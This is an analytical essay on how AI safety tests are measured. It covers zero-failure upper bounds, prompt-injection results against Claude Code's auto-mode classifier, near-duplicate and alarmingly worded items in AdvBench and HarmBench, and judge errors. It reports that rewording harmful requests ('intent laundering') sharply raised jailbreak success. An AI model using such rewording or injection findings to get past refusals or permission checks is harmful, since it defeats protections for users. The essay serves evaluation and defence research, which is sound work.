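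Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that two versions of the attack succeeded in three of five runs and a third in four of five, and repeats Rehberger's caution that these aren't a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. But even 15% is far above 4.1%, the most that the more cautious reading of the commissioned test allows.

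The two results don't contradict each other, because an upper bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used them unchanged on every model in the comparison. Rehberger wanted to see whether the reported zero would hold against a targeted attack.

Kaur states formally that a clean result on prompts from one source places no limit on the failure rate for prompts from another, unless the tester can justify an assumption that connects the two. Suppose 5% of the attacks that an agent meets are of a kind missing from the test, and 60% of those succeed. The overall success rate will be at least 3%, even if the agent stops every attack of the kinds that the test included. An attacker who knows which kind is missing can use it every time.

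Other tests of auto mode found quite different miss rates because they sampled different situations. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced an ordinary permission request with a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands and missed 11%, while the testers caught only 13.6%. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

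Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% on real traffic for an earlier version of the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* describes an independent test on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The miss rate in that test was much higher, largely because the classifier didn't check file edits. A buyer who had seen only the 17% figure would not have known about that gap.

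Prompt-injection results for Opus 5 also vary between tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. If those scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. A headline that mentioned only the browser result would leave readers too confident.

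### What testers should report

A fuller statement of the result could have prevented much of the argument over auto mode. Anthropic did publish the number of scenarios and runs, so anyone can calculate both upper bounds. It also published the success rate without auto mode and named the model the attacks were optimised against. Many developers publish less. Kaur reviewed nine documents AI companies had released about their models and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly the outcomes were correlated.

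Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results. The tester names the harm and states what counts as one trial, the number of trials and failures, and how many times each prompt ran. The tester also gives the exact upper bound and a second bound that allows for similar prompts. For red-teaming, Kaur also asks how often the method would succeed against a model known to be unsafe and against an acceptable one.

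The check against an unsafe model is also valuable for fixed sets, because a clean result means nothing if the attacks never work on anything. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so they can work. Results for each scenario would show how much the repeated runs added, which the totals can't. The runs were nearly redundant if GPT-5.6 Sol's 42 failures under automatic review came from five scenarios, but each run added a good deal of information if the failures were spread over 30 or more.

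Readers also need to know how many tests came before the clean one. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a tool on fresh lists of 520 prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.57%. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean result, so the chance of at least one clean result is about 64%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers can't rely on the upper bound. Kaur therefore wants developers to register the harms, sampling method and decision criteria before they start.

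Fixing a tool and rerunning the same prompts causes a similar problem, since the developer may have repaired only the failures on the list. Apollo avoided this by keeping some of its attacks secret. After Anthropic improved the classifier, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. These imperfect results are better evidence that the repair works on attacks the developer hasn't seen than zero misses on the original prompts would be.

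A defensible summary of the Claude Code test is that no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and that the success rate for attacks chosen in the same way is probably below about 4%. Rehberger's result would not surprise someone who had read that summary. People could still disagree about how closely the 72 scenarios resemble the attacks that users will face. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to settle that, and Kaur knows of no public one.

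## Whether test prompts and their scoring are sound

An upper bound on a tool's failure rate is useful only if the prompts test what they were meant to test and the judge scores the answers correctly. Critics of the best-known prompt sets doubt that either condition is met.

A good test item resembles something a person might send. It is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so informed people would agree on its label. It differs enough from the other items to add information, and a judge can tell from the output whether the tool failed. Few items meet all four criteria well. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is clearly harmful and easy to score, but a serious attacker would probably word it differently.

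### Alarming words and near-copies

In *Intent Laundering*, Shahriar Golchin and Marc Wetter use word counts to show how often AdvBench and HarmBench contain openly alarming language. They distinguish words that are alarming in themselves, such as "steal", from words that are harmless alone but incriminating in a phrase, such as "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write like this, so a model could pass the test by reacting to the words. They cite earlier work on how attackers behave, but they did not compare the prompts with a sample of real misuse.

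They also looked for near-copies, using software that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to another item. At 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has far fewer near-copies, but at 0.85, 16% of its items still resemble another, compared with 3.5% in a mathematics sample of the same size.

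Part of the gap probably comes from the format. AdvBench's items are one-sentence commands, many with the same opening words, while the mathematics problems are longer and describe different situations. But when Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group of near-copies at a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of AdvBench's 520 items remained. If the items in a group always had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be about 207, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would be 1.4% instead of 0.57%.

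With the alarming wording removed, mean attack success across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on those 207 items, and from 10.55% to 79.10% on 200 HarmBench items.

### Whether the rewritten prompts were still harmful

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse harmful requests mostly because of the wording, not the intent. This follows only if the rewritten requests kept the same harmful intent and the judge scored the answers correctly.

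The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compared each answer with a description of the original harm. Scoring was stricter for the rewritten prompts, where an answer counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and usable in the real world, while answers to the original prompts only had to be unsafe. However, GPT-5.1 had also rewritten the prompts, and it may have been biased toward accepting its own versions as faithful.

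Three experts labelled a random sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with their majority on safety in 90% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 82%. Even if all ten disagreements were safe answers that the judge called unsafe, an error of that size would only lower the AdvBench figure to about 77%, so judge error can't explain most of the rise. The experts agreed on whether an answer was usable only 77% of the time, so that part of the definition is less reliable. Golchin and Wetter report no separate human check that each rewritten request kept its original purpose.

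The rewriting also changed more than the alarming words. To measure the effect of those words, the researchers would have needed a version that kept them and made only the other changes. Their result is strong evidence that a model's refusal of an AdvBench prompt is a poor guide to how it will respond to other ways of seeking the same harm, but weaker evidence that alarming words are the reason.

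### The comparison with ordinary queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity in vocabulary of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. Their similarity in meaning was almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

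This shows that a failure rate on AdvBench is a poor guide to how often a tool will fail in ordinary traffic. It doesn't show how far AdvBench is from real attacks, because the sample represents ordinary use. A set of attack prompts should differ from requests for recipes and help with homework, and Golchin and Wetter list being unlike everyday prompts as one mark of a real attack. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still be close to what attackers send.

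### Disputed labels

People often disagree about whether an item is harmful, even with detailed instructions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave human labellers at Cisco a rulebook for each category of harm and 392 HarmBench conversations to label. The harassment rulebook is over 300 lines long. When three labellers judged whether the user intended harm, they were not unanimous on 2.3% of conversations for hate speech and 30.1% for non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture. Three models from different companies, given the same rulebook, were not unanimous on 8.4% of conversations for non-violent crime.

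The definition of a category can affect labels more than the choice of labeller does. When one model labelled the conversations for non-violent crime under several definitions, including those of OpenAI and Meta, the labels based on different sources' definitions disagreed on 21% to 59% of conversations. HarmBench names its categories but gives no written boundaries for them. A guard built to a narrow definition can therefore get a high miss rate for letting through prompts its developer never meant to block.

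Berlin and Swanda recommend having a strong model apply the rulebook, because people can't keep all its rules in mind. They examined 91 cases where the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed, and traced the disagreements to human habits such as assigning a conversation to only one category. But they wrote the rulebook themselves, so they judged the labellers by their own reading of it. Their results show that models apply a detailed policy more consistently than people do, but not whether the policy's criteria are right.

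Answers are harder to label than prompts. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a test in several languages, ten people judged each item after reading the relevant safety rule. Their individual labels matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for plain queries but 72.6% for models' answers. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 pairs of prompt and answer. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so the models' failure rate was 15.3% or 9.8%, depending on whose labels were used.

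Models also disagree about labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two of the models it compared gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of a sample from the BeaverTails dataset. Labels can still be useful when annotators disagree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people who relabelled borderline prompts that a strong guard had got wrong agreed only moderately (κ = 0.55), but a guard trained on their labels scored slightly better than one trained on the original labels (F1 of 0.811 against 0.800).

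Even a prompt set with undisputed labels can produce a score that is hard to interpret. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, collected 3,133 prompts from AdvBench and three sets about malicious code, then had five models sort them into requests for working code and requests for knowledge. Their final collection has 1,554 requests for code and 388 for knowledge, all 388 from AdvBench. A model that refuses to write malware but explains how it works could get the same refusal rate on a mixed set as a model that writes malware but refuses to explain it. The second model is more dangerous because it supplies ready-to-use malware. Young and Moody leave it to a companion study to test whether models treat the two kinds of request differently.

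### How a judge distorts a low failure rate

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are failures. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the good outputs.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 387 | 9,613 | 10,000 |

The tester would report a failure rate of 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate. About three quarters of the reported failures would be false, because the 3% error rate applies to 99 times as many outputs as the 90% detection rate.

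If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can work backwards. Let *m* be the measured failure rate, *s* the share of failures that the judge catches and *c* the share of good outputs that it correctly passes. The true rate is then

θ = (*m* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087/0.87, or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI tests scored by a model.

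With this judge, the uncorrected failure rate is too high for tools whose true rate is below about 23% and too low for tools above that. Measured differences between tools are therefore smaller than the true differences. If a new version of a tool halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls only from 4.74% to 3.87%, a drop of less than a fifth.

To estimate the judge's error rates, the tester needs a calibration set of outputs labelled by both people and the judge. This set has to be very large when failure rates are low. Suppose it contains 200 failures and 200 good outputs, and the judge scores 1,000 new outputs. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected estimate of 1% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the tester can't distinguish a nearly perfect tool from one that fails 3% of the time. Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the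 judge's 3% false-flag rate from only 200 good outputs. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 percentage points would take about 6,000 hand-labelled good outputs, however many new outputs the judge scored.

Having people read everything the judge flags is often easier. With these error rates, they would read about 39 of 1,000 outputs, find nine real failures, and miss only the one the judge didn't flag.

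The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every tool. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration set for several models can add a large bias, especially with a weak judge. Suppose two tools both truly fail 1% of the time. The judge wrongly flags 5% of good outputs from the first, which explains its refusals at length, and 1% from the second, which refuses curtly. If the tester corrects both scores using the average false-flag rate of 3%, the first tool appears to fail 3.3% of the time and the second gets a negative rate, which the tester would report as zero.

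### How accurate judges are

Three papers report how many errors of each kind their judge made when people checked a sample of its verdicts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used the guard model Llama Guard 3 as its judge. *SARSteer* (2025) tested a defence for models that take audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) looked for weaknesses linked to language and to references to time.

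| Paper | Answers checked | Agreement with people | Safe answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | 94.8% | 5 | 0 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 90.8% | 43 | 3 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 86.7% | 10 | 26 |

All three agreement rates look respectable, but the judges err in different directions. The judge in *SARSteer* flagged 43 of 314 safe answers, or 13.7%. In every case the model had refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for instance by explaining the danger. At the same error rates, the judge would report a failure rate of about 14.5% for a model that truly failed 1% of the time. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* overlooked subtle harms. The paper reports a miss rate of 9.6%, but that is a share of all 270 answers. The other published figures imply that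 the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

Model judges agree with people more often when their instructions are more specific. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge with human labels on 236 answers. Trained safety classifiers agreed with people on 69–87% of the answers, and general-purpose models with a generic instruction on 81–87%. When the general-purpose models received a separate list of criteria for each prompt, including what not to count as harmful, agreement rose to 89–95%. The model that had written the criteria agreed most often, and the other two reached about 90%.

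Automated judges do much worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) attacked four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests and collected 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average.

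Llama Guard 3 had agreed with people on 94.8% of answers in the sample of 97. The low accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* contradicts this less than it seems to, because another judge had already rated every answer in that study harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals that make up most of an ordinary test. The low accuracy therefore applies to doubtful answers and would be too pessimistic for a whole test. The researchers also did not label answers that the first judge had rated safe, so they can't say how many harmful ones it missed.

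False flags matter most when an attacker makes many attempts and the tester counts a success as soon as the judge flags one. With a false-flag rate of 3%, a model that never fails would have a 95% chance of at least one flag in 100 independent attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. It also identifies 41 requests that judges score more reliably, with an average accuracy of 70%. A tester who uses only those requests gets more reliable scores but no longer tests the harms that are difficult to judge.

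The judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, agreed only moderately on individual answers, with κ between 0.47 and 0.66. Their average scores over many answers still showed broadly the same trends. This gives some reassurance to buyers comparing tools, but not to developers who want to state a failure rate.

### When the filter is also the judge

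Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and a classifier recognises 90 of them. Used as a filter, the classifier blocks those 90 and lets the other ten through to users. If the tester also uses it as the judge, it misses the same ten, and the tester reports no failures. A different judge that also caught 90% of harmful answers would find about nine of the ten, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the filter's.

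*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small master's project with 50 prompts per test, used the same classifier to filter answers and to judge them, and acknowledged that any blind spot would affect both. The results suggest that the classifier also flagged harmless answers. It counted 98% of jailbreak attempts as successful without the filter, and still counted 90% with a filter that replaced every answer scoring 0.5 or more with a standard refusal. If the judge used a similar threshold, it should have found almost nothing left to flag. It read each answer together with the prompt, so it was probably flagging refusals because of the harmful prompts beside them.

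Using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because a judge trained on the same data as the filter may have learned the same shortcuts, such as WildGuard's tendency to trust refusal phrases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, when it would have stayed near 50% if the judges' mistakes had been unrelated. A majority vote among such judges would often repeat the mistake.

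### What crude prompts can still catch

Defenders of blunt prompts can cite Golchin and Wetter's own results. With the original wording, attack success on HarmBench ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o to 36% for a version of Grok 4. A developer who sees 36% has found a serious problem without any clever attack. Li and colleagues found a similar spread across 11 models, which gave unsafe answers to direct requests and well-known jailbreak templates between 2% and 33% of the time. People also send blunt requests in real life, especially if they are distressed, young or careless.

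A good score on blunt prompts is much less informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on none of the original AdvBench items, but on the rewritten ones it had the highest attack success rate of the ten models, 95.65%. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied with Gemini 2.5 Flash for the lowest rate on the original prompts but had the highest rate, 89%, on the rewritten ones. Scores on the original prompts would not have helped a buyer predict which of these models would do better on the rewritten ones.

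The two sides disagree about how people who want harmful help word their requests, which researchers could measure. Golchin and Wetter's criticism depends on whether openly alarming requests are rare in real misuse, while the defence depends on whether they are common enough to matter. Researchers could draw test items from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Harmful requests are rare in it, but Berlin and Swanda have shown a way to sample them. For each category, they took 200 conversations that their software flagged and 1,000 that it classified as safe, then weighted the results to match the real proportions.

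People could label the requests in such a sample, count how many use alarming language, and run the harmful ones on the ten models Golchin and Wetter tested. Success rates near 4% would suggest AdvBench is a fair substitute for this kind of misuse, while rates near 88% would support its critics. Public logs probably contain little from people planning serious crimes, who have good reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations. For those cases, AI companies would have to run the comparison on their own records of misuse and let outsiders check the labels.

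## How many kinds of failure a prompt set covers

A prompt set can be realistic, correctly labelled and well scored, and still include no prompts for some kinds of failure. Supporters of fixed sets propose adding prompts until no gaps remain, but critics doubt that this is possible. The dispute is about coverage, the share of a stated range of situations that the test prompts reach. Nobody can check a claim of broad coverage unless the tester states the range.

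### Counting combinations

Suppose a tester wants to know how a guard handles 12 types of harm in 10 languages, four forms of conversation (such as a single question or a long exchange) and six styles of phrasing. That makes 2,880 combinations. A set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, can cover at most about 18% of them, and only if no two prompts share a combination. If the tester picked combinations at random, repeats would reduce the expected number covered from 520 to about 476, and near-copies would lower it further.

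The variety of a prompt set affects its coverage more than its size does. If all 520 prompts were single questions in English, they could cover at most 72 combinations (12 harms in six styles), or 2.5% of the total. Adding another 5,000 single questions in English would not raise that limit.

Testing a combination once also gives little information about its failure rate. After one prompt without a failure, the 95% upper bound on that rate is still 95%. To get the bound below 1% for every combination, the tester would need 299 independent prompts without a failure for each, or about 861,000 in all.

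Software engineers have the same problem when testing programs with many settings. One of their solutions is a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values (or every group of three, and so on) appears together at least once. In this example, there are 120 pairs of harm and language alone, and each prompt can cover only one of them, so a pairwise set needs at least 120 prompts, and 120 are enough to cover all the other pairs too.

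| What the set must include | Fewest prompts | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 12 | 0.4% |
| Every pair of values | 120 | 4.2% |
| Every group of three values | 720 | 25% |
| Every combination | 2,880 | 100% |

Testing pairs relies on the assumption that most failures come from only a few interacting factors, according to *TestifAI* (2026), which describes a testing method for neural networks. Suppose the guard misses messages about self-harm in Hausa, but only in long conversations. That failure depends on three values, and the 120-prompt set may well miss it because it has only one prompt about self-harm in Hausa, in one of the four forms of conversation.

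Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much pairwise sets miss. The four models they tested answer questions about images and aren't safety tools. They altered the images in five ways and the questions in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations on 1,500 questions, so they could work out exactly what any smaller test would have missed.

Two Qwen models were tested on combinations of alterations, using only the questions that each model still answered correctly after each alteration was applied alone. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed. Pairwise sets of 25 tests found 53% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other. Random sets of the same size found 43% to 44%, and testing the strongest alterations first found 65% to 68%.

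The best method started with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models. It found about 80% of the vulnerable questions in 25 tests, so knowing where earlier models failed helped more than covering every pair. But the method requires extensive results from earlier models, and it would be late to find a failure unlike any of theirs.

### What existing benchmarks look for

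In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they look for. Of these, 170 test known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new instances of known risks, for example through automated red-teaming. Five test problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as errors on data unlike the training data. Only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen. One makes several models interact, which can reveal herding that wouldn't appear in a test of one model.

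These counts describe what the designers set out to test, not how many failures each kind of benchmark finds. A test of known risks can turn up a new one by chance. The lack of variety is clearer from how the tests work. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 use isolated single-turn exchanges, so they would cover only one of the four forms of conversation in the example. Only 72 come with a statement of which risks they leave out.

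The way benchmarks report their results makes gaps harder to see. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates, in which a mild insult and instructions for a weapon each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. They typically publish a rate without a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell whether a type of harm was tested with ten prompts or a thousand.

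A stated list of risks makes it possible to compare how much different benchmarks cover. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, takes its list from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its designers compared three older benchmarks with the list, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of the detailed categories. This figure measures coverage of types of harm only. AIR 2024 uses single-turn prompts, and a benchmark's coverage figure isn't lowered for omitting a risk that no regulator or company has written down.

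### Measuring what a prompt set leaves out

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, also try to measure coverage, but they use the tested model's internal activity instead of a written list of situations. They give the model 100 known harmful prompts, record its internal activity and extract the 64 main directions in which that activity varies. They then use six measures of how many of these directions, or combinations of them, a test set activates.

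A useful measure of coverage should not rise when a prompt set gains only rephrased or harmless prompts. On a public set called SorryBench, new harmful prompts raised the six measures by an average of 5.8%, and successful jailbreaks raised them by 7.7%. Rephrased copies raised them by only 1.7% and harmless prompts by 0.8%. Harmless prompts raised older measures, which track individual artificial neurons, by an average of about 22%.

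However, the 100 starting prompts determine which harms the score covers. If they omit a harm, a test set can omit it too and still score well. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial tools.

In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), Chen, Yan and colleagues describe SafeAudit, which looks for gaps in benchmarks for agents. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that an ordinary user might trigger in an environment such as an email account, and describes how each could go wrong. For instance, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might pick one without asking. The language model then turns these patterns into specific requests, varying the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent. In the main experiment, it wrote 500 requests for each environment from 25 patterns.

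The researchers converted a benchmark into rules to decide which of these cases it already covered. For each benchmark case, a model wrote a rule specific enough to stop the agent from failing. The researchers kept a small set of rules that prevented all the failures in the benchmark. They added these rules to the agent's instructions and ran it on the new cases. If the agent still acted unsafely on a case, they counted that case as uncovered.

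The table gives the range of uncovered rates across the four environments tested for each benchmark, as a share of all the new cases.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

In one case, the user wanted the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link in that email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious one. A prompt set made of harmful requests would not have included this case, because the user's request was not an attack.

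Chen and colleagues conclude that more than 20% of unsafe behaviour was not covered. This is true for the average of the table's 36 measurements, which is about 31%, but not for AgentHarm, where every result is below 20%.

The uncovered rate depends on the agent and the judge as well as the benchmark. In the email environment of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 56.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% for GPT-5, probably because GPT-5 is better at applying a rule to a case that the rule's author didn't have in mind. With a second judge, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 45.8%. These figures are good evidence that an agent can pass a benchmark and still fail in similar situations, but they don't give the share of all unsafe situations that the benchmark misses.

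As SafeAudit generated more cases, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. The cases may by then have covered most of the ways the agent could fail in that environment, or the language model may have run out of new patterns to write. Either would produce the same curve. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

### Widening one dimension at a time

A tester who can't cover every combination can still change one dimension and see whether scores fall. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) does this with 21,640 items in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. Native speakers wrote or checked the items. The researchers scored guards with AUPRC, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. The best possible score is 100.

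One part of the set consists of prompts from older English benchmarks and their translations. On these, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. The drop varied widely between guards. The smallest version of PolyGuard fell from 91.3 to 75.8, while GPT-4o, used as a guard, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3. A company with customers in Myanmar could choose the wrong guard if it looked only at English scores.

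Culture was harder to define as a dimension than language. In one part of the set, native speakers wrote clearly safe or clearly harmful prompts about local festivals, landmarks and public figures, and the guards performed well. Another part contained requests for content that would be unacceptable in a particular country, such as an article encouraging people to break a local taboo. Prompt scores there were 36.4 points lower than on the general prompts, even in English. A tester who used only the first part could have recorded "Southeast Asian culture" as covered and missed this weakness.

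The 36-point gap probably overstates how much worse the guards do on the part about taboos. A guard that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, and that share is probably lower in this part because the researchers counted borderline prompts as safe. The comparison between languages is more reliable because the same items appear in both.

*TRACE* instead broadens the types of text that a guard has to judge. It contains 1,993 prompts and 5,000 sets, each with a prompt, a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The reasoning can contain dangerous detail even when the final answer is a refusal. Across 18 guards, the average F1 was 75.75 on prompts, 66.31 on reasoning and 70.53 on final answers. WildGuard scored 86.37 on prompts but 59.63 on reasoning.

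The mix of safe and unsafe items also explains part of the drop here. Unsafe items make up 57% of the prompts but 46% of the reasoning, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 73 on prompts and 63 on reasoning. Reasoning and final answers have nearly the same mix, so the four-point gap between their scores is better evidence that reasoning is harder to judge.

Adding a language to a prompt set doesn't always reveal a weakness. In *TRACE*, 17 of the 18 guards scored higher in Chinese than in English on prompts, and all 18 did on reasoning, though the Chinese items may be easier because the two languages were sampled separately. Some of the worst results occur only in particular combinations. For one of the ten types of attack in the set, the larger PolyGuard's F1 on reasoning was 15.25, compared with 82.57 overall. A tester who varied the type of attack only on prompts would not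 have seen that result.

### Growing a set from its failures

A tester can also expand a prompt set by adding cases similar to each failure found. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, tried this with 16 people writing system prompts. Their software suggested user messages that the current instructions might handle badly. When the model gave a wrong answer, the participant explained what was wrong and labelled a few similar messages that the software generated. The participant then revised the system prompt and compared the model's answers before and after. Every labelled message stayed in the test set.

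Participants built larger and richer test sets with this method than with a baseline tool, and their revisions changed the model's behaviour more consistently. The study is small, and a larger set doesn't necessarily have higher coverage, since ten variations on one mistake may all belong to a single combination in the grid. Such variations are useful for checking that a repair works beyond the original example, but the tester still needs suggestions from elsewhere to discover other kinds of mistake.

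Before the experiment, Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build products with language models. The interviewees said unexpected cases appeared once colleagues, testers or early users tried the product. Red-teaming also turns up cases that the designers didn't anticipate.

### Vassilev's argument about finite guardrails

Some critics think that no amount of growth can be enough, and they can now cite a mathematical argument. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved that some prompt can always get past a developer's guardrails, however many the developer adds.

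Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that prints this forbidden prompt is longer than *n* bits", and a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always make one longer by adding harmless text. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore can't be printed by any program of *n* bits or fewer.

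Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could search through every forbidden prompt and every possible proof until it found a verified case, then print that prompt. The program would need about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. For large *n*, this total is less than *n* bits, so the program would have printed a prompt that only longer programs can print. This contradiction means the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt.

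This argument limits what a checker can prove about the complexity of forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow without a further step, because a guard can block a prompt without computing how long a program would have to be to print it. By the article's own definitions, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A guard that blocks everything would be useless, but it is finite and lets no attack through. A proof that robust guardrails are impossible would therefore have to require that the guard let ordinary users work, and this one doesn't.

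A second theorem in the article covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists in principle. In practice, the list is too long for anyone to write down, as Vassilev also points out.

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a related result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* and is more explicit about its limits. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI agent and must decide whether each will ever perform a forbidden action. Watching a program run can reveal a violation, but no method of checking can confirm the safety of every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one, so certifying it as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture.

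Pérez-Acle says that the theorem gives no probability of harm and doesn't imply that agents in use will fail. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to cause it and was not typical of the rest. A gatekeeper can avoid the problem by admitting only programs from a list it can check.

Passing a finite test set never proves that a tool handles every possible prompt, because another tool could give the same output on every test prompt and still fail on one outside the set. But this doesn't show that failures are common or that an attacker would find one quickly. A tester can still cover all 2,880 combinations in a stated range and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for prompts drawn by a stated method.

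Vassilev's advice is sensible even without the proof. According to NIST, he wants red teams to keep searching for new attacks, developers to keep updating their guardrails, and organisations to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. Nasr and colleagues' success against recent defences supports this approach more strongly than the proof does.

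### Whether coverage predicts later failures

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing whether sets with higher coverage find more of the failures that turn up later. They might not, since Wan and Wang cite earlier work on neural networks in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably mean finding more defects. Wei and colleagues showed that successful jailbreaks raise their coverage measures, which is encouraging but a weaker result than predicting new failures.

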